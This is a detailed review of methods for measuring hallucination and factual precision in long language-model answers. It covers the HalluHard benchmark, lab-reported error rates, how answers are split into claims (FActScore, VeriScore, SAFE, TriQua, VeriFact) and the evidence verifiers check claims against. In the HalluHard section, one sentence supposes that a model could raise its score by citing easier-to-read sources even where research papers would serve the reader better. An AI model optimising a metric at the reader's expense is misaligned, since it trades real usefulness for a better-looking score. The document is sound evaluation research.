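Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and the medical questions from published guidelines. Half of the papers had between 5 and 30 citations, and half had more than 1,000. The coding questions involve Python, Scala, R and Elixir. Experts in each field reviewed the questions.

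After each answer, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, for three rounds in total. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources in the text. The judge, a pipeline built on GPT-5-mini, extracts claims with their citations, searches for the cited sources and reads them in full, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source is wrong, does not exist or does not support the claim. In one example, a model cites the real SimpleQA paper but describes its questions as time-sensitive, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

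Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for invented software packages, imports and functions, and fails the whole answer if it finds any. The overall average therefore combines a rate per claim in three fields with a rate per answer in programming.

| Field | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, web search |
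|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

These hallucination rates, which come from a sample of the questions in every field except coding, are far higher than the error rates on older benchmarks. GPT-5-thinking without web search had a rate of 64.8% on HalluHard, while *HalluHard* reports a rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family on LongFact. But the two rates measure different things, because HalluHard counts a true statement with the wrong citation as a hallucination. A model without web search has to recall its sources from memory.

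Some of the questions cover familiar topics, such as how survival analysis, a standard branch of statistics, handles incomplete observations. Yet every model without search had a hallucination rate of at least 75% on the research questions, so much of the difficulty must come from having to cite rather than from the subject matter.

On HalluHard's research questions, web search cut the share of claims with a wrong or invented reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Claims that went beyond what the source supports remained common, at 29.5% for Opus and 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. HalluHard suggests that the two models differ partly because Claude cites more encyclopedias and GPT cites more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models cannot open. If so, a model can score better by choosing sources that are easier for it to read,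 even where a research paper would be more useful to the reader.

Follow-up questions also changed hallucination rates. In the three fields with citations, rates rose in later rounds, and 3% to 20% of the wrong references from the first answer reappeared. In programming, rates fell, probably because the conversations moved from broad requests to narrow fixes.

The researchers tested the effect of obscurity separately with 350 short questions. Some asked about invented artworks and papers, and others about real ones that few people know, such as works shown in local galleries. Models often declined to answer about the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure ones. This is probably because the training data contains a little about a real but obscure subject, enough for a model to recognise it but not enough to describe it. That would make obscure subjects a harder test than invented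 ones.

The reliability of the exact rates depends on the judge. On about 120 claims from research answers, the judge agreed with the human consensus on whether the source supported the claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The two human annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the claims. The judge's agreement rate is good for such a difficult task, but the sample covers only ten answers from one of the four fields.

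### What the laboratories report

OpenAI's August 2025 report on GPT-5 shows that the older prompt sets now leave little room for improvement. OpenAI took prompts from LongFact and FActScore but replaced the original scoring. Its o3 model listed the relevant claims in each answer and then, with access to the web, marked each as true, false or unsure. The company charted the error rates with web browsing in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and without it in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

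| Prompts | GPT-5-thinking, browsing | o3, browsing | GPT-5-thinking, no browsing | o3, no browsing | GPT-4o, no browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 0.7% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 5.9% | 0.9% |
| LongFact, objects | 0.8% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 7.9% | 1.1% |
| FActScore biographies | 1.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 24.2% | 5.6% |

LongFact can still identify models that make many errors, such as o3, but it no longer separates the better ones. Without browsing, GPT-4o did slightly better than the newer GPT-5-thinking. With browsing, the small version of GPT-5-thinking matched or beat the full one on both parts of the benchmark. When only about one claim in a hundred is wrong, a few grader mistakes are enough to change the ranking.

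Models still score differently on FActScore's biographies when browsing is off, presumably because some of the subjects are obscure. When the models can look those people up, most of the difference between GPT-5 models disappears on FActScore too.

For *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, OpenAI also tested its models on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. On these prompts, 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for o3 and 12.9% for GPT-4o. GPT-5-thinking's rate was four to six times its rate on the public sets. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of GPT-5-thinking's answers and 22.0% of o3's. Realistic prompts thus showed the progress since GPT-4o much more clearly than LongFact did.

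The grading of these prompts is less certain than the decimal places in the scores suggest. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic grader on only 75% of claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the humans did. This is plausible, since checking claims is tedious, but OpenAI was judging its own grader.

Few comparable results exist for LongFact. The public leaderboard *LongFact Concepts* on LLM Stats lists only GPT-5, with a score of 0.7%. The page gives SAFE as the scoring method, but this figure matches the error rate that OpenAI obtained with o3 as the grader.

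Laboratories also still rely on short questions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, measures hallucination with SimpleQA. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes three short-answer tests of factual knowledge: SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and the multilingual ECLeKTic. Such tests are cheaper to grade and still leave room for improvement. Mythos Preview answered about 70% of questions correctly on each of SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience.

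OpenAI still tests long answers with prompts modelled on its own traffic. According to Aigazine's report on the GPT-5.2 system card, 0.8% of claims were wrong for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. The rate for GPT-5 Thinking is about a quarter of the 4.5% that OpenAI published in August 2025, but the reported share of that model's answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grading or the model itself between the two reports. The prompts are private, so outside researchers cannot rerun the test to find out which.

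## Splitting an answer into claims

The number of claims to check in an answer depends on how it is split. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) ran several splitting methods on the same texts. On average, FActScore's prompt produced 22.9 claims per text, VeriScore's produced 8.3, and DyDecomp, which learns when to leave text whole, produced 1.7. Factual precision is the share of these claims that are supported, so the splitting method affects how much each error lowers the score. Splitting can also change what the claims mean.

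### Instructions and worked examples

The prompt for splitting a sentence with a language model usually contains an instruction, a few example sentences with their lists of claims, and the sentence to split. FActScore cuts an answer into sentences and tells the model to "breakdown the following sentence into independent facts". It includes the same seven examples every time, plus an eighth found by searching for one similar to the sentence being split.

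Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, tested which parts of the prompt matter. They split 6,000 existing biographies, 500 from each of 12 models, in several ways. Telling the model to split "as much as possible" made almost no difference when the examples stayed the same. It produced 32.9 claims per biography, compared with 32.6 for FActScore's wording, and both wordings gave the same list for a sentence about the mathematician John Nash. Cutting the seven fixed examples to one also changed little.

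What did matter was how finely the examples themselves were split. Wanner and colleagues rewrote FActScore's examples by hand, following the philosopher Bertrand Russell, for whom an atomic fact is a property of one thing or a relation between things. They combined this with a theory of meaning that grew out of Donald Davidson's work, in which a sentence about an action describes an event and each detail is a separate statement about that event. On this view, "The Tellin Bridge opened in 1887" has the form

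$$\exists e\,[\,\text{opening}(e) \wedge \text{theme}(e, \text{Tellin Bridge}) \wedge \text{in}(e, 1887)\,]$$

"The Tellin Bridge opened in 1887" can be split into three claims: there was an opening, what opened was the Tellin Bridge, and the opening happened in 1887. With examples in this style, the same model produced 43.5 claims per biography.

Grammar rules can also split an answer into claims. A program called PredPatt picks out verbs and the phrases attached to them, and a language model then turns these fragments into sentences. PredPatt can only use words from the original sentence, but it still made mistakes. It turned a statement that Nash earned bachelor's and master's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", and a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil".

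Methods also differ in how much text they give the model at once. FActScore's method gives it one sentence at a time and does not replace pronouns, so a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty yielded the claim "His notable film credits include The Game." Later methods therefore include some of the surrounding text. VeriScore's prompt includes up to three sentences before and one after, and Magomere and colleagues use two on each side. DyDecomp works on whole answers.

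### Atomicity, coverage and coherence

Wanner and colleagues judge a list of claims by three properties. Atomicity means each claim is as small as possible. Coverage means the list includes everything the original sentence asserts, and coherence means it includes nothing else. Their example is the deliberately wrong sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic."

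A reference work would describe Babbage as an English mathematician, philosopher and engineer. Different lists of claims drawn from this one sentence would get very different scores when checked against such a source.

| Quality of the list | What the claims say Babbage was | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| Good on all three | A mathematician; a philosopher; a food critic; French | 2/4, or 50% |
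| Low atomicity | A French mathematician; a philosopher and food critic | 0/2, or 0% |
| Low coverage | A mathematician | 1/1, or 100% |
| Low coherence | A mathematician; a philosopher; a food critic; French; an engineer; a dancer | 3/6, or 50% |

The list with low coherence gets the right score by luck. It counts "engineer" in the answer's favor and "dancer" against it, although the answer contains neither word.

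To compare methods without having a perfect list for every sentence, Wanner and colleagues devised DecompScore. A language model checks each claim against the sentence it came from, with no outside evidence, and the score is the average number of claims per passage that pass. For a splitting method D and passages y₁ to y_N,

$$\text{DecompScore}(D) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{a \in D(y_i)} \mathbb{1}[\,s_a \text{ supports } a\,]$$

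where D(yᵢ) is the list of claims from passage yᵢ and s_a is the sentence that claim a came from. The researchers then ran the ordinary FActScore check on the same claims, this time against Wikipedia.

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | DecompScore | Claims that the sentence supports | Average FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in Russell's style | 43.5 | 42.3 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
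| "As much as possible" instruction | 32.9 | 32.1 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 98.1% | 33.0% |

The WiCE prompt comes from an earlier dataset of claims in Wikipedia articles. It produces fewer than half as many claims as the Russell-style examples, but the average FActScore is the same. All the methods except PredPatt score within about two points of each other. At least for biographies, the number of claims affects the average less than incoherent claims do. FActScore also lowers the score of answers with few claims, which may have reduced the WiCE prompt's average.

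Scores for individual models varied more. GPT-4's biographies scored 35.6% with PredPatt and between 51.1% and 56.1% with the five other methods. With PredPatt, GPT-4 dropped from first place to third, behind ChatGPT and the much weaker Alpaca 65B. GPT-4's long sentences probably gave PredPatt more chances to make mistakes.

Wanner and colleagues recommend the method with the highest DecompScore, provided that reading the claims also shows good coverage and atomicity. This check is important because repetition alone can raise DecompScore. A program that listed every claim twice in different words would double its score.

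Even the method with the highest DecompScore missed some claims that people would list. For a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death, no method produced the claim that he had died without adding the date or the place. FActScore's prompt tends to produce a series of claims, each repeating the last and adding a detail. If the first claim is wrong, the later ones are wrong too, so one mistake counts several times.

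The researchers also suggest deleting every claim that is not supported by the sentence it came from. This is sensible, but its effect on the scores is hard to interpret. For ChatGPT's biographies, the filter removed about 2% of the claims generated with FActScore's prompt and raised the score from 52.2% to 59.9%. So few deletions could raise the score this much only if they were concentrated in very short answers. Some of the biographies were refusals, which may explain much of the increase.

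### Which claims belong on the list

Biographies consist almost entirely of statements that a source could confirm. Answers to other prompts mix such statements with advice, examples and opinions, so a metric needs a rule for handling this other material.

SAFE extracts claims using FActScore's prompt with a short task description added, rewrites each claim to replace vague references, and then filters the claims for relevance. Song and colleagues found that the filter removed some verifiable claims. Rewriting and filtering were also slow and expensive in 2024. GPT-4 took 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another, and the fixed text of the prompts for these two steps alone cost about $1.70.

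VeriScore does all of this in one step. The prompt marks one sentence, includes the sentences around it and, if the text answers a question, puts the question at the top. The model extracts claims only from the marked sentence and uses the rest to fill in names. The process then repeats for the next sentence.

The prompt limits extraction to verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state that include the details needed to identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." is one claim under this definition, although FActScore's method would probably split it into several. A claim counts as supported only if the evidence supports every part of it.

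Song and colleagues tested whether the prompt ignores other material by counting claims in several kinds of GPT-4 answers. Short stories had 0.03 claims per sentence, or about one in a typical 34-sentence story. Explanations for laypeople had 1.71, biographies 2.08 and LongFact answers 2.24. These differences are in the expected direction, but they don't measure whether the model picked the right claims within each answer.

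Three annotators then compared lists of claims from VeriScore and SAFE for 120 texts, 15 from each of eight datasets. They chose the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. Of their 360 choices, only 26 favoured SAFE, and 19 of those were close calls. All three annotators agreed on 99 of the texts.

The result is less decisive than it looks. To save time and money, Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance check, which is supposed to remove claims not worth checking. They also gave annotators instructions that matched VeriScore's goal, and did not ask them which list covered the answer better or would lead to more accurate verdicts.

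The annotators' comments still show problems with extracting every claim. SAFE's lists included "My grandpa assembled a TV", which nobody outside the family could check. They also included "3.2 is a number", which doesn't need checking, and "All My Sons has key themes", which is true of any play. SAFE split a statement about Longwood House, where Napoleon lived in exile, into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. One statement therefore counts several times, as with the Cambridge answer in WildHallucinations.

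Models also make mistakes when deciding which sentences are verifiable. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied answers about videos. They counted a sentence as verifiable if a viewer could see or hear what it describes, but not if it only draws a conclusion. On 580 human-labelled sentences, the best combination of model and prompt reached a balanced accuracy of 84.2%, the average of its accuracy on verifiable and on unverifiable sentences. The task differs from VeriScore's, but the result suggests that this kind of filter makes a fair number of mistakes.

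Ambiguous sentences are another problem, because a program that guesses their meaning may check a claim that isn't in the answer. The prompt by Magomere and colleagues has the model first decide whether a sentence contains anything verifiable and then rewrite it so that it makes sense alone. If the question and the neighbouring sentences do not settle what a word refers to, the model flags the sentence as impossible to rewrite and extracts no claims from it. This prevents wrong guesses, but it leaves vague sentences unchecked.

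Claimify (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) also works in several stages, an approach Magomere and colleagues criticise as slow and costly. Metropolitansky and Larson proposed judging a list of claims by whether the text entails each claim, whether each claim can stand alone, and whether the list covers the text. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) use the first two tests in *TriQua* and do not blame the splitting method for ambiguity already in the answer.

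### What a claim loses when it stands alone

Smaller claims make it easier to see which part of an answer is wrong, but a small claim may leave out something it needs to be true. In an example from *VeriFact*, a model wrote that the price of gold could fall sharply if people no longer wanted gold jewellery. SAFE turned this into "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more". The verifier then has to judge an unconditional forecast that the model never made.

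Splitting can also remove a causal link. The same answer used the word "making" to connect a cause with its effect, but none of SAFE's claims included the connection. When the cause and effect are listed only as separate claims, both can be true even if one did not lead to the other, so a wrong explanation can get full marks.

Some statements cannot be split. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements. The shorter claim "The impeachment of Andrew Johnson set a precedent" leaves out what the precedent was.

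VeriFact measured how common such losses are. Four annotators read 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to real users' prompts, and judged 12.68% to be incomplete. Of these, 51% had lost a condition (as in the gold example), 38% had an unclear reference, and 6% were comparisons that left out what was being compared. SAFE also missed an average of 1.24 claims per answer about causes, conditions or timing, compared with the 24.5 claims it extracted.

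VeriFact repairs these lists after SAFE has split the answer. Three language models look for incomplete claims. They also look for missing claims, with the help of a program that finds words in the answer that appear in none of the claims. If any of the three flags a problem, a model rewrites the claim or adds a new one. Together, the three models caught 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing ones that people had found. They also raised many false alarms, but the researchers consider these harmless, since a complete claim should still be correct after rewriting. That is probably true in most cases, though any rewrite could add something that was not in the answer.

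In a test of five methods, 22.5% of VeriFact's claims were incomplete, compared with 56.7% of SAFE's and 70.4% of FActScore's. These rates are much higher than the 12.68% because the researchers chose answers in which SAFE had made many such mistakes. GPT-4o judged which claims were incomplete, and it was also one of the three models that VeriFact used to find them. This could have favoured VeriFact, but a version without GPT-4o did nearly as well, at 26.3%.

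Incomplete claims can distort scores by getting the wrong verdict. When people completed the claims by hand, the verdict changed for 24.9% of them. Supported claims became much rarer and contradicted claims more common, which suggests that lost context usually makes a model look more accurate than it is. If the same rate applied to the 12.68% of claims that were incomplete in the first study, about 3% of all verdicts would change. That would hardly matter for a model with a precision of 75%, but it is more than the error rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 on LongFact.

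### Keeping the details attached

The methods that followed FActScore differ in what context they restore to a claim after splitting. SAFE replaces pronouns and phrases such as "the company". Molecular Facts (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) and DnDScore (2025) also rewrite claims after splitting. Liu and colleagues say both focus on identifying which person or thing a claim is about while adding as little as possible. VeriScore adds times and places. VeriFact's annotators traced only 38% of incomplete claims to unclear references, so identifying the right person or thing would still leave most of those claims incomplete.

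Adding details to a claim creates a different problem, because one wrong detail can make the whole claim false. Suppose an answer says, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." VeriScore keeps this as a single claim, so if only the year is wrong, the answer gets no credit for the population. Splitting it gives "France has a population of 64.5 million", which may be false if the overseas departments are included.

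TriQua, which Liu and colleagues introduced in August 2026, is designed to avoid both outcomes. It stores a simple claim as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches any conditions as labelled qualifiers. The core of the population claim is (France, has population of, 64.5 million), with one qualifier for the year and another for the exclusion. The search and the verifier receive the core and its qualifiers together, which preserves the context. If the evidence does not support the whole claim, the verifier marks which parts are wrong.

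The core and each qualifier count as one unit, and the score is

$$\text{TriQuaScore} = \frac{\text{supported units}}{\text{all units}}$$

If the year is wrong, the population claim scores 2/3 instead of zero. TriQua also removes duplicate units. For example, a sentence about two trophies that the footballer Ronaldo won at Corinthians produces two claims, each with the qualifier that he played for the club, but the answer gets credit for that qualifier only once.

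Liu and colleagues tested TriQua on 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had checked. With the largest Qwen3.5 model, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore and 8.5 for RefChecker, which uses cores without qualifiers. TriQua's scores were closest to the human ones with all five models they tried, but the gains were modest.

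RefChecker's good result suggests that biographies rarely depend on the kind of context that qualifiers preserve. The human scores were also shares of small claims, which favours methods that count small units. RefChecker had more difficulty with LongFact answers, which deal with more abstract topics. A language model judged that the text supported 92.9% of RefChecker's claims, compared with 98.5% for TriQua and 97.0% for VeriScore. VeriScore's claims were the easiest to understand alone, but Liu and colleagues noticed that this was sometimes because it had added information that was not in the answer. No human scores exist for those LongFact answers, so it is unclear how much TriQua's qualifiers would improve the final score on such topics.

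### When splitting helps the verifier

Splitting an answer into claims sometimes makes checking less accurate, though it is meant to make checking easier. *Decomposition Dilemmas*, a 2025 paper by Hu, Long and Wang, sorts splitting errors into lost context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and changed meaning. According to Liu and colleagues, the paper found that splitting can reduce accuracy when the original claim is short and the verifier is strong, because mistakes in the list of claims carry over into the verdict.

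Liu and colleagues found the same on ClearFacts, a collection of short but difficult claims with evidence. They measured performance with F1, which falls when a verifier accepts false claims or rejects true ones.

| Method | F1, largest Qwen3.5 model | F1, smaller Qwen3.5 model |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| TriQua | 85.9% | 83.5% |
| VeriScore | 83.6% | 82.5% |
| RefChecker | 81.1% | 81.5% |

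Splitting had little chance to help in this test. Each claim came with its evidence, so splitting could not help by making searches more precise. The rule for combining verdicts also puts claims with many parts at a disadvantage, because one rejected part is enough to reject the original claim. TriQua's main weakness was rejecting too many true claims.

Magomere and colleagues used the same rule when they tested single sentences, so a sentence passed only if all its claims did. FActScore's prompt split each sentence into about 11 claims and VeriScore's into fewer than three. If a verifier wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, a true sentence has a 91% chance of passing when split into three claims and 72% when split into 11. VeriScore's prompt did better than FActScore's on these sentences, which is consistent with this arithmetic.

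FActScore averages the verdicts, so one wrong rejection among 11 lowers the score only a little. The evidence against splitting therefore applies most directly to all-or-nothing measures, such as the strict score in WildHallucinations, and less to ordinary factual precision.

Splitting too little can also lower accuracy. Across six settings, Magomere and colleagues compared verdicts with human labels using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported texts. DyDecomp produced 1.7 claims per text and scored 65.9%, about the same as FActScore's prompt, which produced 22.9 claims per text. VeriScore's prompt produced 8.3 and scored 69.8%. However, DyDecomp ran on different models from the other two, so the number of claims may not be the only reason for its low score.

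The researchers then trained a small, 8-billion-parameter model to split text in a way that suits a particular verifier. Training rewarded it when the verifier reached the right verdict and when another model rated the claims as well formed. The trained model produced 8.1 claims per text and scored 71.8%. With only the prompt and no training, the same model scored about 69.2%, so the prompt's reasoning steps alone gave no advantage over VeriScore. Four of the six test settings used the same kind of biographies as the training data. The verifier was the same throughout, so a model trained this way may not do as well with a different one.

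The best size for a claim also depends on how the checking works. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, looked for errors without outside evidence. They asked a model the same thing several times and tested whether the answers agreed, either claim by claim or sentence by sentence. Each sentence contained about five claims, and checking claim by claim generally separated right from wrong statements better.

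The exception was a method that turns each statement into a question and asks the model to answer it repeatedly. It usually gave better results with sentences than with claims. The claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" leads to the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", which has several correct answers because she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. The full sentence lists all five professions, so its question has one complete answer.

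### Faithful lists that change from run to run

Most of the claims on these lists reflect what the answer said. Wanner and colleagues found that the original sentence supported 97.2% of the claims from FActScore's prompt. Liu and colleagues found rates above 99% for TriQua, VeriScore and RefChecker on biographies, with either of two language models as judge. On LongFact, the rates under the stricter judge were 98.1% for TriQua and 95.7% for VeriScore. All of these verdicts came from language models, and Liu and colleagues' two judges agreed only moderately on some of the finer error categories. Still, the results are consistent enough to suggest that invented claims are a minor problem for well-designed prompts.

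Even when a list of claims is faithful to the answer, it can vary between runs. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Small changes in most lists could explain this result, because a single difference makes two lists count as different, but large changes are also possible. The answers typically had 25 to 30 claims. If each claim had a 97% chance of coming back unchanged, a list of 27 would be identical only 44% of the time.

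Two of the researchers also read 300 items that VeriScore had extracted, and both judged that 24 of them (8%) were not claims. That is high for a method designed to extract only verifiable claims. The rate may be lower in ordinary answers, because 50 of the items came from a model that had learned to answer almost everything in a few words, and such short answers contain little to extract.

Results from Amatya and colleagues give some idea of how this instability affects scores. When they repeated a SAFE evaluation of one model on 64 prompts, its F1@100 changed by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to +5.0). Changes in the verdicts, as well as in the lists, may have contributed. In their first comparison, a model trained for factuality had beaten its untrained version by 2.7 points, which is within that range. They then scored both models again on 190 prompts in a single session, comparing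 them prompt by prompt. The gain was again 2.7 points, but with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 4.2, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

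## The evidence that claims are checked against

The same claim, even a true one, can pass one verifier and fail another because they use different sources of evidence. FActScore uses Wikipedia, while SAFE and VeriScore search the web. Some newer verifiers open the pages that a search finds instead of relying on the short previews in the results.

### Four knowledge sources

The narrowest source is the Wikipedia article about the answer's subject. A program splits the article into passages and gives the verifier the ones that best match the claim. This takes few resources, and anyone with the same copy of Wikipedia can repeat it. But the article may leave out much of what is known about the subject, and many subjects have no article. The saved web pages in WildHallucinations cover more subjects, and checks against them are just as repeatable.

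VeriScore sends each claim to Google as a search query through Serper, a paid service that returns search results to programs. The verifier receives the title, link and preview text (the snippet) of up to ten results, but not the pages themselves.

Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval, an agent that checks research reports. It reads the whole report for context, plans several searches, and summarises the documents it finds. It then generates follow-up questions about details missing from the summaries. It keeps searching until it has enough evidence or runs out of budget.

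| Knowledge source | Coverage | Repeatability | Cost | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Wikipedia article | Only what the article includes | High, with the same copy | Very low | Fixed at the date of the copy |
| Saved web pages | About six pages per subject in WildHallucinations | High | Mostly a one-off cost of collecting pages | Fixed at the date of collection |
| Live search snippets | Most of the web, but only a line or two per page | Results change over time | Low | Mostly current |
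| Full documents read by an agent | Most of the open web, in depth | Both the results and the agent's searches can change | $0.21 to $1.16 per claim for DeepFact-Eval | Mostly current |

### When the search finds nothing

With all four sources, a true claim counts as unsupported if the search finds nothing about it. The 320 claims that people labelled for VeriScore suggest how often this could happen.

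| What the search results showed | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They supported the claim | 176 | 55% |
| They contradicted the claim | 9 | 2.8% |
| They left at least part of the claim unsettled | 128 | 40% |
| They both supported and contradicted part of the claim | 7 | 2.2% |

The results left about 14 claims unsettled for every one they contradicted. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged the last three groups into a single "unsupported" label. Language models also did worse with three labels than with two.

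Some of the unsettled claims were too vague to check. One was that an unidentified systematic review of sex differences in the effects of nicotine appeared in a particular journal in 2019. In other cases, the results covered parts of a claim but not the connection between them. For the claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, no result mentioned both the tigers and the era. Another claim, that Germany is keeping its competitive edge, would take many documents to establish.

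The supported claims that Song and colleagues examined were more like encyclopedia sentences, and the snippets often contained nearly the same statement. Checking against snippets therefore probably favours models that stick to simple, well-documented statements over those that explain how facts connect.

Retrieving more search results helps, though lower-ranked results are less often informative. Annotators counted a result as informative if it supported or contradicted the claim. The top result was informative for 35.6% of claims, and each of the next four for over 30%. The rate was 27.0% to 29.2% for the sixth to ninth results and 13.3% for the last. Since the results together settled about 58% of the claims, a verifier given only the top result would have missed the evidence on at least one claim in five.

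### What whole pages add

*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that many inconclusive verdicts come from relying on search snippets, rather than from a lack of evidence online. The snippets averaged about 24 words and often broke off mid-sentence, while the full pages averaged 7,054 words. FaStfact downloads the pages, cuts them into chunks, and gives the verifier the chunks that best match the claim. To save money, it skips the search for claims that the extraction model is already confident about.

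One example is the claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore's snippets contained growth figures for other periods, so its verdict was "not enough evidence". FaStfact found a page with a table of yearly sales, which rose from 297 million phones in 2010 to 1,424 million in 2015, and correctly rejected the claim.

The verifier was right to reject the claim, but its reasoning was inadequate. It rejected the claim because growth varied from 59% in the first year to 14% in the last, but "27% annually" could reasonably describe an average. The claim is wrong on that reading too, because the table implies an average of about 37% a year.

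The different verdicts in this example would not change a factuality score, because both count as unsupported. Whole pages raise the score only when they support a claim that the snippets neither supported nor refuted. They are still useful to a reader who wants to know which statements are false.

On 400 answers that people had checked, FaStfact's overall score was 0.780, close to the human score of 0.792. VeriScore gave 0.899 and SAFE 0.960. Missing evidence can't explain why those two scores were too high, since it would have lowered them. FaStfact also extracts claims differently, and its score penalises lists of claims that are too long or too short, so the comparison is better evidence for the whole system than for reading full pages. The annotators made the human labels by correcting FaStfact's output, which probably favours it.

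FaStfact also used fewer tokens, about 5,600 per answer compared with 22,800 for VeriScore. But it cannot read pages behind a paywall, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that it will perform poorly where reliable information is scarce.

Whether a verifier uses snippets or documents matters much more for research reports. Huang and colleagues tested several GPT-4.1-based verifiers on sentences from these reports. One, FIRE, can run follow-up searches but still works from snippets. Another, GPT-Researcher, is an existing research agent that they adapted to check claims.

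| Verifier | Evidence | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | Snippets | 52.5% | Negligible |
| SAFE | Snippets | 55.9% | Negligible |
| FIRE | Snippets | 58.5% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | Documents | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | Documents | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | Documents | 83.4% | $1.16 |

The published error rates imply that about 61% of the test claims were supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have scored higher than all the snippet-based verifiers. SAFE recognised only 41% of the supported claims. According to Huang and colleagues, such verifiers often default to "unsupported" when the search fails, and claims in research reports rarely match a single sentence in a source.

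The test may overstate DeepFact-Eval's performance, because experts had revised the labels after reviewing its verdicts and evidence. Its lead over the snippet-based verifiers is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it, but the exact margin is uncertain.

Reading documents one claim at a time is also expensive. Checking a typical WildHallucinations answer, which has 27 claims, would cost about $31 at $1.16 per claim. In 2024, Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to evaluate 400 answers with VeriScore, or about $2.60 per answer, including claim extraction.

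### The same biographies, checked twice

Amatya and colleagues measured the effect of the knowledge source more directly. They took biographies written by a model without factuality training and by versions of it trained with five factuality methods, and checked each claim against ten web search results. They then used the same verifier to check the claims against the subject's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, with a keyword search selecting the most relevant 25-word passages.

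When claims were checked against Wikipedia instead of web results, precision fell by about twenty points for every model that wrote full-length answers. For the untrained model, it fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, and the average number of supported claims per biography dropped from 12.0 to 5.5. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results supported, and nearly all the claims it supported also had support on the web.

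The ranking of the models also changed with the evidence source. With web evidence, the models trained with FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model. With Wikipedia, both scored above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. A researcher who used only Wikipedia would therefore conclude that FactGRPO had made the model more accurate.

Most of the claims that lost support in the Wikipedia check were probably backed by real evidence that the check did not find. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the verdicts by hand, and where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the claims that the verifier had accepted on web evidence.

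The researchers confirmed only 78% of the rejections based on Wikipedia, so the verifier also rejected some claims that the article supported. The short passages may be one reason, since 25 words can include a date without the name of the event. The twenty-point drop is therefore due partly to coverage and partly to how well the search and the verifier worked.

### Sources that conflict, go out of date or are wrong

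When sources conflict, the verdict depends on the verifier's rule. In the WildHallucinations example with two job titles for Dongmei Zhang, a verifier that needs only one supporting passage could accept either title. VeriScore would reject both because it requires that no result contradict any part of the claim.

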